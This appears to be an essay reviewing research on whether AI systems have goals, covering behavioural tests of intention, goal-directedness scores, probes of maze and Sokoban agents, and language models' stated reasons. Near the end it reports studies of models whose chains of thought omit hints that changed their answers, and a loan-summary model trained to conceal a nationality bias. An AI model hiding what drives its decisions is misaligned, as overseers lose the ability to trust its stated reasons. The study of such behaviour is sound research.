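If the policy values open chests, having them opened for free would make staying put better than walking, so it intended to open them. One free chest would not be enough, since 1 is less than 1.4. If the policy values keys, having the chests opened for free would give it no reason to stay put, so opening them was a side effect of its walking.

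An agent that values open chests also intends to get keys as a means, because it could go straight to the chests if it already had enough keys. For this reason, Ward and colleagues count necessary steps towards a goal as intended.

The calculation requires us to know the agent's utilities, which we are trying to discover. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which we fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. By this test, the original CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, since it ran on to the end even when the coin was right in front of it. An agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get the coin.

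For the key collector, an experimenter could start the maze with every chest already open. If the agent still gathered the keys, opening chests was not its goal. This test has the same weakness as a devaluation test on a frozen network, because the agent may never have seen a maze full of open chests and might keep gathering keys out of habit. The experimenter could also give the agent all the keys at the start. An agent that wanted to have keys should then stop looking for them, but this one sometimes chased the keys it was already carrying. Perhaps the sight of a key attracted it more than the prospect of having one.

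Fixing an outcome can also change something else that affects the system's behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, the model refused. Naming the explosive probably made the model recognise what it was translating, or gave more weight to its training to avoid harm. Taken at face value, though, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him.

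The definition concerns what an agent is trying to bring about, so it doesn't cover everything people call intentional, such as the environmental damage that Knobe's chairman knowingly caused. It also assumes that the agent chose its action. Davidson's climber never chose to let go, so it doesn't follow that he did so on purpose, even though he would have been just as happy to keep his grip if that had rid him of the weight.

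Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version applies to a very broad range of systems. Ruth's thermostat leaves the window shut if something else keeps the kitchen cool, and opens it on a hot day whether or not there is smoke. The test correctly identifies cooling as what the thermostat does and clearing smoke as a side effect, but it would be rash to conclude that the thermostat, a bent strip of metal, intends anything.

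## Can the degree of goal-directedness be measured?

Ward and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, but other researchers have tried to put goal-directedness on a continuous scale. One group measures how well a goal predicts what a system does, and another measures how much of its ability a system uses when given a goal.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett held that we can attribute goals to anything whose behaviour we predict better by doing so. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

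Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and makes one move. Suppose it goes to the cheese nine times out of ten. Someone who thinks it moves at random will give each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who thinks it is trying to get the cheese, but is a little unreliable, can give a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.9, and will usually predict better.

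To make this precise, we need to know how an unreliable cheese-seeker would behave. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a range of model mice, one for each average amount of cheese that a mouse could get. Each model mouse is as random as it can be while still getting that amount, so its behaviour has no pattern that the goal doesn't require. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, a model mouse goes to the cheese with probability

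p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably it pursues the cheese. The score of a real mouse, or of any other system, is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's policy and U is the utility function, which gives the value of each outcome. D is a decision, |D| is the number of options it offers, and Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes the decision. π* is one of the models, and π*(D | Pa_D) is the probability this model assigns to the option the system takes. E_π is an average over what the system does. The formula takes the model that predicts best and adds up its improvement over random guessing across all decisions.

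The best model of a mouse that goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time is the model mouse that does the same, so its score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37.

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | β of the best model | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
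| never | minus infinity | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can put a minus sign in front of the score of a system that does worse than chance.

The score doesn't change if we double every utility or add the same amount to each, but it depends on the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten such choices, and gets each right 90 per cent of the time, scores 3.68, over five times as much as a perfect mouse with only one choice. This makes scores from different environments hard to compare.

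The measured degree of goal-directedness also depends on how difficult the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew them towards it. When only one square counted as the goal, the best possible agent scored 37.8. The scores were 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for goal areas of two, three and four squares. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it, because more policies would reach it.

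If nobody knows the system's goal, a researcher can search many utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. In the same grid, this gave scores between 32 and 36 whatever the size of the goal area, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that valued only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the reward they were supposed to maximise.

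This search needs limits, because a utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does will predict its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude the system's own actions from the outcomes the function can reward. They remark that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

The score can't always distinguish a means from an end either. Suppose Ruth's window controller can affect the smoke alarm only by clearing the smoke. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the controller's score for the smoke, under the best utility function, must then be at least as high as its score for the alarm, even if someone built the controller solely to keep the alarm quiet.

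### Cannot or does not try

A mouse with a blocked nose may go the wrong way as often as a mouse that doesn't much care for cheese, and both would get the same score. Arghal and colleagues raise this problem for behavioural measures in general, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

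GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random]).

E[R_π] is the average reward the model earns, and E[R_random] is what it would earn by acting at random. E[R_best] is the most any policy could earn with the model's level of ability. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. One model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm but reaches only 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. Another model measures so badly that it could reach 16 cm at most. It does reach 16 cm, so it scores 1, even though its tower is shorter.

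Everitt and colleagues used four tasks of this kind, with three to five simulated blocks:

- build the tallest tower from two blocks, after measuring any block as often as you like with an inaccurate ruler;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible;
- work out that division and then build the towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and one update in five includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia;
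- do the same without knowing the heights, so that you have to measure the blocks first.

To measure a model's capabilities, they tested it on each part of the task separately. For example, they asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

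The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached 1 on every task, given the margin of error. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved in a way we would call weak-willed in a person. It measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then carried on without doing so.

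The scores measured more than how capable the models were. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to instructions, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

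The length of the conversation can't fully explain why the models did worse when they had a whole task to manage. Everitt and colleagues took the three Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task.

This is good evidence that the models could have done better, but it doesn't show that they weren't trying. Someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle may be unable to do both at once, however hard she tries. Everitt and colleagues answer that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to combine the parts, but a model could know how the parts fit together and still be unable to manage them all. A model may also have learned other aims in training, such as finishing quickly, that compete with building a good tower.

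The score can also be too high. A model that makes little effort on the separate parts will seem less capable than it is, which raises its score. A model that is equally lazy about everything would score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, which is plausible but hard to verify for a language model.

### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

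Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They object that MacDermott and colleagues' definition would therefore make every mouse in the maze goal-directed towards cheese that isn't there.

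The formula gives every mouse in the empty maze a score of 0. All policies earn the same utility there, so the only model mouse is the random one, which predicts no better than random guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all mice there are equally goal-directed. This is only trivially true, because no behaviour in that maze could earn a different score.

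They are right that the score misses something. A mouse that sniffs in every corner of an empty maze may well be looking for cheese, just as Ruth may search the whole house for keys she has left at work. But MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a system may have a goal even when evidence for it is lacking.

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. They are unsure whether the original proof covers this case, because the mouse does make a choice. The proof does cover it if the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, because every policy then earns the same utility and the score is again 0. If the utility also depended on how long the mouse took to fall in, the score could be higher, but that would be a different goal.

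Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory deal with such cases. But in these mazes, acting at random earns as much as the best possible policy, so the method's formula gives a score of 0/0, which is undefined. That is reasonable, because if nobody can do better or worse at a task, their results don't show whether they are trying.

It is harder to decide how finely to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to a goal. A tennis player, for example, may want to win or to win in under an hour. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can compare two such goals if they predict different behavior in the environment, as they did for the agents that preferred the nearest squares. In a maze with one piece of cheese, "this piece" and "any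 piece" predict the same moves and get the same score. This is the same problem as the coin at the end of the level, and we can address it the same way, by changing the maze.

No series of mazes will settle every detail of a goal, but a goal can be vague in some details and still be a real feature of behaviour. People's goals are vague in this way too. Ruth wants the smoke out of her kitchen, and there may be no fact about whether she wants it out within four minutes or within five.

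Neither of the original papers answers the objection about several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If the first mouse sees the second walk away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which is true. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues assume a single agent, and Everitt and colleagues' models had no rivals.

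A researcher could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. The formula would then apply, but the score would describe the first mouse only when it faces that rival. This is a serious practical limitation, but there could still be something to measure, just as a chess position can have a best move that is hard to calculate.

### Relative to what?

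Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues make the related argument that anyone who measures agency must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as causing its own actions, pursuing a goal and adapting. They call these choices a reference frame. Without some principle for choosing one, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so.

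*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and so not an objective feature of a system.

A measurement can be both relative and objective. A passenger who walks towards the front of a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we have chosen the maze, the possible moves and the value of cheese, the mouse's score of 0.37 is a fact that anyone can check.

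But while we can convert one speed into the other by adding the speed of the train, no rule converts the mouse's score for getting cheese into its score for avoiding hunger. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of a reference frame and that it is unclear how to defend choosing one. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number is *the* degree to which a system is goal-directed. Their title claims more than their argument supports, though, because how well a model fits a system doesn't depend on who is observing it.

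They are less sceptical than the title suggests, and accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to run realistic simulations and observe features such as how persistently an agent behaves, without first deciding what its goals are. But measuring persistence still requires deciding what the agent is persisting in, so much of the choice they hoped to avoid remains.

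### A high score for a compulsion

A degree of intention can mean how committed an agent is, how much control it has, how many of the usual marks of intentional action are present, or how confident an observer is that the action is intentional. MacDermott and colleagues' score is closest to a measure of control, since it rises as the mouse gets the cheese more reliably. But it also falls when the goal is easy to reach by accident, which affects an observer's confidence but not how well the agent controls what it does.

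The score also differs from the observer's confidence, although it determines how fast that confidence grows. Ten trials with the 90 per cent mouse give an average of 3.68 nats of evidence, which typically multiplies the odds of cheese-seeking over random movement by about 40. After a hundred trials the observer will be practically certain that the mouse is seeking cheese, but its score will still be 0.37 nats per trial.

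Everitt and colleagues' score is closer to a measure of commitment, or at least of effort. Neither score requires the system to be aware of what it is doing or to have a reason for doing it, so Ruth's thermostat could get the highest possible score for keeping the kitchen cool.

A compulsive agent could also score high. Suppose Clare steals on nine of ten visits to a shop, and leaves empty-handed on the tenth because a police officer is standing by the display. If the utility function values only stolen goods, she scores 0.37 per visit. Someone who would steal even in front of the officer scores 0.69. That person responds to fewer reasons than Clare but scores higher because they steal on every visit.

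We can correct this by adding a large penalty for arrest to the utility function. Clare then behaves in the best possible way and scores 0.69, while the other person's score falls. But we have to know that arrest matters before we can include it, and a low score for a single goal may only mean that the agent also cares about other things. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about ethics, which often requires us to pursue a goal less than fully. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

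Habits can also score high, since a rat that presses a lever out of habit still gets the sugar. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score describes behaviour only in the conditions where they measure it, and suggest that changing those conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes tests that intervene on a system, to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. For the rat, this would mean recalculating its score for sugar after outcome devaluation.

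## What does looking inside a policy add?

Scores for goal-directedness depend only on what a system does. With a trained network, researchers can also examine what happens between input and output. The network processes its input in layers, each of which calculates a set of numbers called activations. If some activations represent an outcome or a plan, and the network's behaviour depends on them, researchers have evidence that they could not get from its behaviour alone.

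### How a probe works

Activations mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from them. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether Ruth's window network registers smoke. She runs the network on a few thousand sets of sensor readings, records the activations of one layer each time, and labels each record "smoky" or "clear". The probe sees only the activations and the labels. A linear probe, the simplest sort, has a list of weights for each label. It multiplies the activations by the weights and adds up the results. If two activations are 2 and −1, and the weights for "smoky" are 1.5 and 0.5, then "smoky" scores

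1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5.

The probe chooses the label with the higher score, and the engineer tests it on readings it has not met.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe may have computed the answer itself, so the engineer should check that a similar probe does worse when given only the raw sensor readings. The network may also carry information that doesn't affect its output. If it receives a rain reading that makes no difference to the window, a probe might still detect the rain from its activations. To find out whether the network uses what the probe detects, the engineer has to change the activations and see whether the window moves.

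Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used classifiers to look for goal-directedness in general. They compared two methods of generating policies, such as choosing actions at random and finding a near-optimal policy for a random set of rewards. A policy's score is the probability of getting it by the more goal-directed method, divided by the probability of getting it by the other. If the two methods are equally common and a classifier is 80 per cent sure that a policy came from the more goal-directed one, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small artificial environments with ten states, the best clue was how rarely a policy stayed in the same state.

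Xu and Rivera also compare policies for scarce rewards with policies for plentiful ones, since scarce rewards should require more foresight. To imitate this contrast in a language model, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems in two ways. One version learned from its errors on a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and the other from its errors on every token. A classifier trained on the activations of these two versions could also separate models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, and it placed a model trained on ten tokens between the two kinds.

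This is only a correlation between activations and training history. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so learning from fewer tokens doesn't particularly encourage it to look ahead. The classifier may have detected how much feedback each model received rather than a goal.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case in which researchers did intervene. It examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese that always lay near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

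Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner in 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated. Guessing "cheese" every time would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they allowed for the number of steps, as though seeing cheese nearby attracted the agent even when walls were in the way. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

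The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the information they carry about where the cheese is.

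They could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. It often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. But their control was partial and weakened as the target got further from the route to the top right corner. In small mazes without cheese, the agent's probability of taking each step on the direct path to a target averaged about 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all 11. At 0.65 a step, it would follow a ten-step path without a detour only about 1 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

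Another experiment used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference simply controlled how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it would have made the agent more likely to go for it.

These results are good evidence that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose a route. It is less clear that the network represents reaching the cheese as a goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, we would also need to know the system's attitude to it, because a system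 that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that aims to cause an earthquake.

Anscombe's shopper uses his list to decide what to buy, while the detective following him writes down what he buys, so their lists may contain the same words. Similarly, a probe can show what a network represents, but not whether the representation works as a goal or as a record. The cheese channels look more like the detective's record. The edited agent behaved as if it had false information about where the cheese was, and Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Whatever makes the agent approach cheese presumably lies in how later layers use this information.

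### Rewriting a plan

Wang and colleagues' recurrent network behaved like a planner but might have been following a fixed rule. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for an actual plan inside an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player walks round an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

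The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given an explicit model of the game. Its memory has three layers, which it updates three times before each move. Each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 activations for every square.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban might consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact can be up, down, left, right or never. Since these facts concern the future, the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished playing.

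A linear probe given only the 32 activations for a square predicted both facts far better than a probe given the square's contents. Adding the activations for the eight surrounding squares made little difference, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan in the activations for the square it concerns.

Over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route and replace it with a longer one when the first proved impossible. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the decoded plan kept improving. They also tested the agent at intervals early in its training. The more accurately a probe could decode the agent's plans, the more extra levels the agent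 solved when it had time to stand still first.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited the activations for particular squares according to the rule

g′ = g + w,

where g is the list of 32 activations for a square and w is the probe's list of weights for a label. On the short route they added the weights for "never", and where the long route began they added the weights for the direction that led into it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They did this in 200 levels for the agent's own route and another 200 for the route of a box, and repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

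| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and some sets did much better than others, so almost any disturbance of the short route can sometimes make the agent take the long route. But the probe's weights succeeded much more often, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

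Changing the decoded routes changed where the agent went, so the routes did more than predict its behaviour. In this respect they work like the shopper's own list, and unlike the detective's guess at what the shopper will buy next, which could change without affecting the purchases. The agent never enters a wall, so the weights for "never" may partly represent "wall", and the edit may only have made the short route look blocked. Even then, the agent had to find another way to the same end, as a planner would.

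So the evidence supports the claim that the agent has a plan in the ordinary sense, although the evidence that it evaluates its plans consists mostly of suggestive examples. The edits changed the agent's means but not its end, since it still had to put every box on a target. To find a representation of the end, if there is one, researchers would need an edit that made the agent arrange the boxes differently. The result may also depend partly on the agent's memory, because the researchers used its layout to decide where to look. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

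### A map in a language model

A language model has no grid of activations that matches a maze. Arghal and colleagues, who found that their model sometimes pursued useless keys, also probed it while it navigated mazes without keys. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt described the maze in symbols, marked the goal with a G, and told the model to reach it in as few steps as possible.

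Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before and just after the model reasoned, and trained probes to identify what was on each square. In 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe labelled about 39 per cent of squares correctly, and a larger, non-linear probe about 76 per cent. The larger probe usually found the agent and the goal, but also gave those labels to nearby squares. Its best guess at either position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. The decoded maps were less accurate after the model had reasoned, falling from 75 to 60 per cent.

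The maps might help to distinguish a model that doesn't pursue its goal from one that is misinformed about where the goal is, like the mouse with the blocked nose. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This inference needs caution, because two of the four possible moves in an open maze are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded one at every maze size, which is odd if the decoded map guides the model. Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing one position each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty, and that the fit improves if they consider several likely positions. But considering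 more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

They also decoded plans, using a probe that predicted the next ten moves all at once so that it couldn't extend a route from its own earlier guesses. The best version got the next move right 66 per cent of the time from activations recorded after reasoning, compared with 42 per cent from those recorded before reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. The activations from before reasoning were more informative about longer plans. The probe got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because a route through a maze often runs straight for several squares.

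The interventions worked much less well than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and the best move was different. In 456 attempts at a single layer, the model's move never changed. It did change when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, but replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it the other maze, and replacing everything at the last token before its answer is much like giving it the other answer. They suggest that the information is spread across layers. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between the decoded maps and the model's behaviour, so for now the evidence from the maps and plans is correlational.

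The prompt also supplied the goal. A model asked to count the walls in the same maze might represent the position of the G just as well. Researchers could compare the probe's results on the two prompts to see whether it detects an aim or only careful reading.

The model's detours towards useless keys are more interesting, because the prompt contained no instruction to collect keys for their own sake. But the map probe had no label for keys, so the probe can't show whether the model represented a useless key as something to get.

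### Does an internal state mean anything by itself?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can identify beliefs, desires or intentions without much more attention to behaviour. They use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance depends on the setting and the stakes, while her beliefs depend on the evidence and stay much the same outside court. A probe that detects what a system treats as true would pick out both. It might even have learned to detect what experts widely believe, if that matched the "true" and "false" labels in its training data.

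Intentions raise a similar problem. Friedman and Duede discuss the features for rhyming words that become active in a language model before it writes a line. The model may settle on "hat" while "cat", which would also rhyme, continues to influence what it writes. The contemporary philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that intentions involve. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a plan B in reserve and let it affect how they carry out plan A, as Holton's cyclist does when he carries both the library books and the laptop in his bag. We can't tell from the features alone whether the model is uncommitted or is prudently keeping a backup plan.

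Friedman and Duede want researchers to start by observing how a system behaves as its prompts, tools and previous conversation vary. They use an example from neuroscience, the study of electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Biologists studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede expect looking inside language models to explain less than observing behaviour does, though they don't think researchers should stop doing it.

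They are right that internal findings need behaviour to be meaningful. Bush and colleagues could label the squares only by watching where the agent went, and the cheese channels would be of little interest if the agent ignored cheese. But intervening on a policy's internals also tests its behaviour, and can do things that changing the maze can't. By altering only the Sokoban agent's plan, researchers made it take the long way round while the short route was still open.

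Chalmers traces the choice of evidence to the 1970s, when Davidson proposed working out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers calls the corresponding project for machines propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions. He uses these terms loosely enough to apply to a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, so the log doesn't presuppose that the system has a mind.

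If a probe decodes "the goal is two squares to the left", the logger still can't tell from the probe whether to record this as a belief or a goal. The log would also need to include attitudes that aren't active at the time, such as Ruth's intention to visit her sister on Saturday, which she still has while she is asleep. Chalmers suggests that a network would store such attitudes in its weights, whereas most probes examine activations.

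Rajcic and Søgaard looked for goals in the weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can pursue the same goal with very different machinery.

This is weak evidence against the maze and Sokoban studies. The small networks only learned to sort points into groups, so by Butlin's standard they had no goals to find. The classifiers also had to compare the weights of many separately trained networks, while the maze and Sokoban studies examined activations within a single network. But the experiment suggests that researchers can't expect a probe trained on one network to work on another.

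Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may represent only something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in its maze, the mouse has learned to find cheese, but a perfect record of its brain would show a representation of yellow and not of cheese. Similarly, the cheese channels might track any yellow patch. The difference can matter in practice, because Langosco and colleagues' other maze agent learned to find a yellow line and then usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. To find out what the channels track, researchers would have to put something else yellow in the maze.

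## Are a language model's stated reasons evidence of its goals?

A language model can at least answer when asked why it did something, whereas a maze agent can't tell anyone whether it is seeking cheese or anything yellow. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it often contains what look like reasons.

Language models learned to write from people, who often explain themselves, so they would produce fluent explanations whether or not these reflected the causes of their behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets conditions that a model's description of its own internal state must meet to count as introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. A model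 that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but its description may not be grounded, because it may say so only as a result of its training. The model also must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, as someone might infer from their empty plate that they had been hungry.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe a study of chains of thought by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). Chen's team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the right answer. The hint might be an answer that a person had supposedly given, or it might be hidden in the question's metadata. Models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of these cases. (A later passage in *Lessons from a Chimp* gives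 this as the share that left the hint out, which reverses the finding.)

A model's answers vary a little between attempts, so it would make some of these switches even without the hint. Suppose it switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions and mentions the hint on 25 of them. If 20 of the switches were due to chance, the model was right not to mention the hint in those cases. It would still have mentioned the hint in only 25 of the other 80, or about 31 per cent.

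Summerfield and colleagues object that we don't know how often to expect a model to mention a hint, because researchers disagree about how a chain of thought relates to the process that produces the answer. This is a good objection to calling the omissions deceptive, as some researchers have, but it doesn't affect the narrower conclusion that a chain of thought often leaves out something that changed the answer.

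The stated reasons could still be the model's real reasons. On Sandis's distinction, the hint might explain why the model favoured an argument, while the argument was the consideration on which it based its answer. An experimenter could test this, much as Moll could have with the flower-pot, by refuting the argument, leaving the hint in place and seeing whether the model changed its answer.

Lindsey notes that models can also misdescribe how they calculate. In a case Anthropic reported in 2025, a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers described the method children learn at school, although it had computed the sum another way. This is a clear failure of self-knowledge, but we can infer little from it about goals. Someone who catches a ball knows she was trying to catch it, even though she can't describe how her brain worked out where it would land.

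Training can also encourage a model to hide what influences it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to conceal its bias, or it may have acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex more likely, because the training task was so narrow. In either case, anyone who relied on the summaries to learn the model's reasons would miss the bias.

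### Describing a disposition

Models do better at describing their general tendencies. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of particular kinds of choice, such as risky ones, that didn't describe the tendency they illustrated. When the team later asked a model how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", although nothing in the prompt suggested this. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this experiment.

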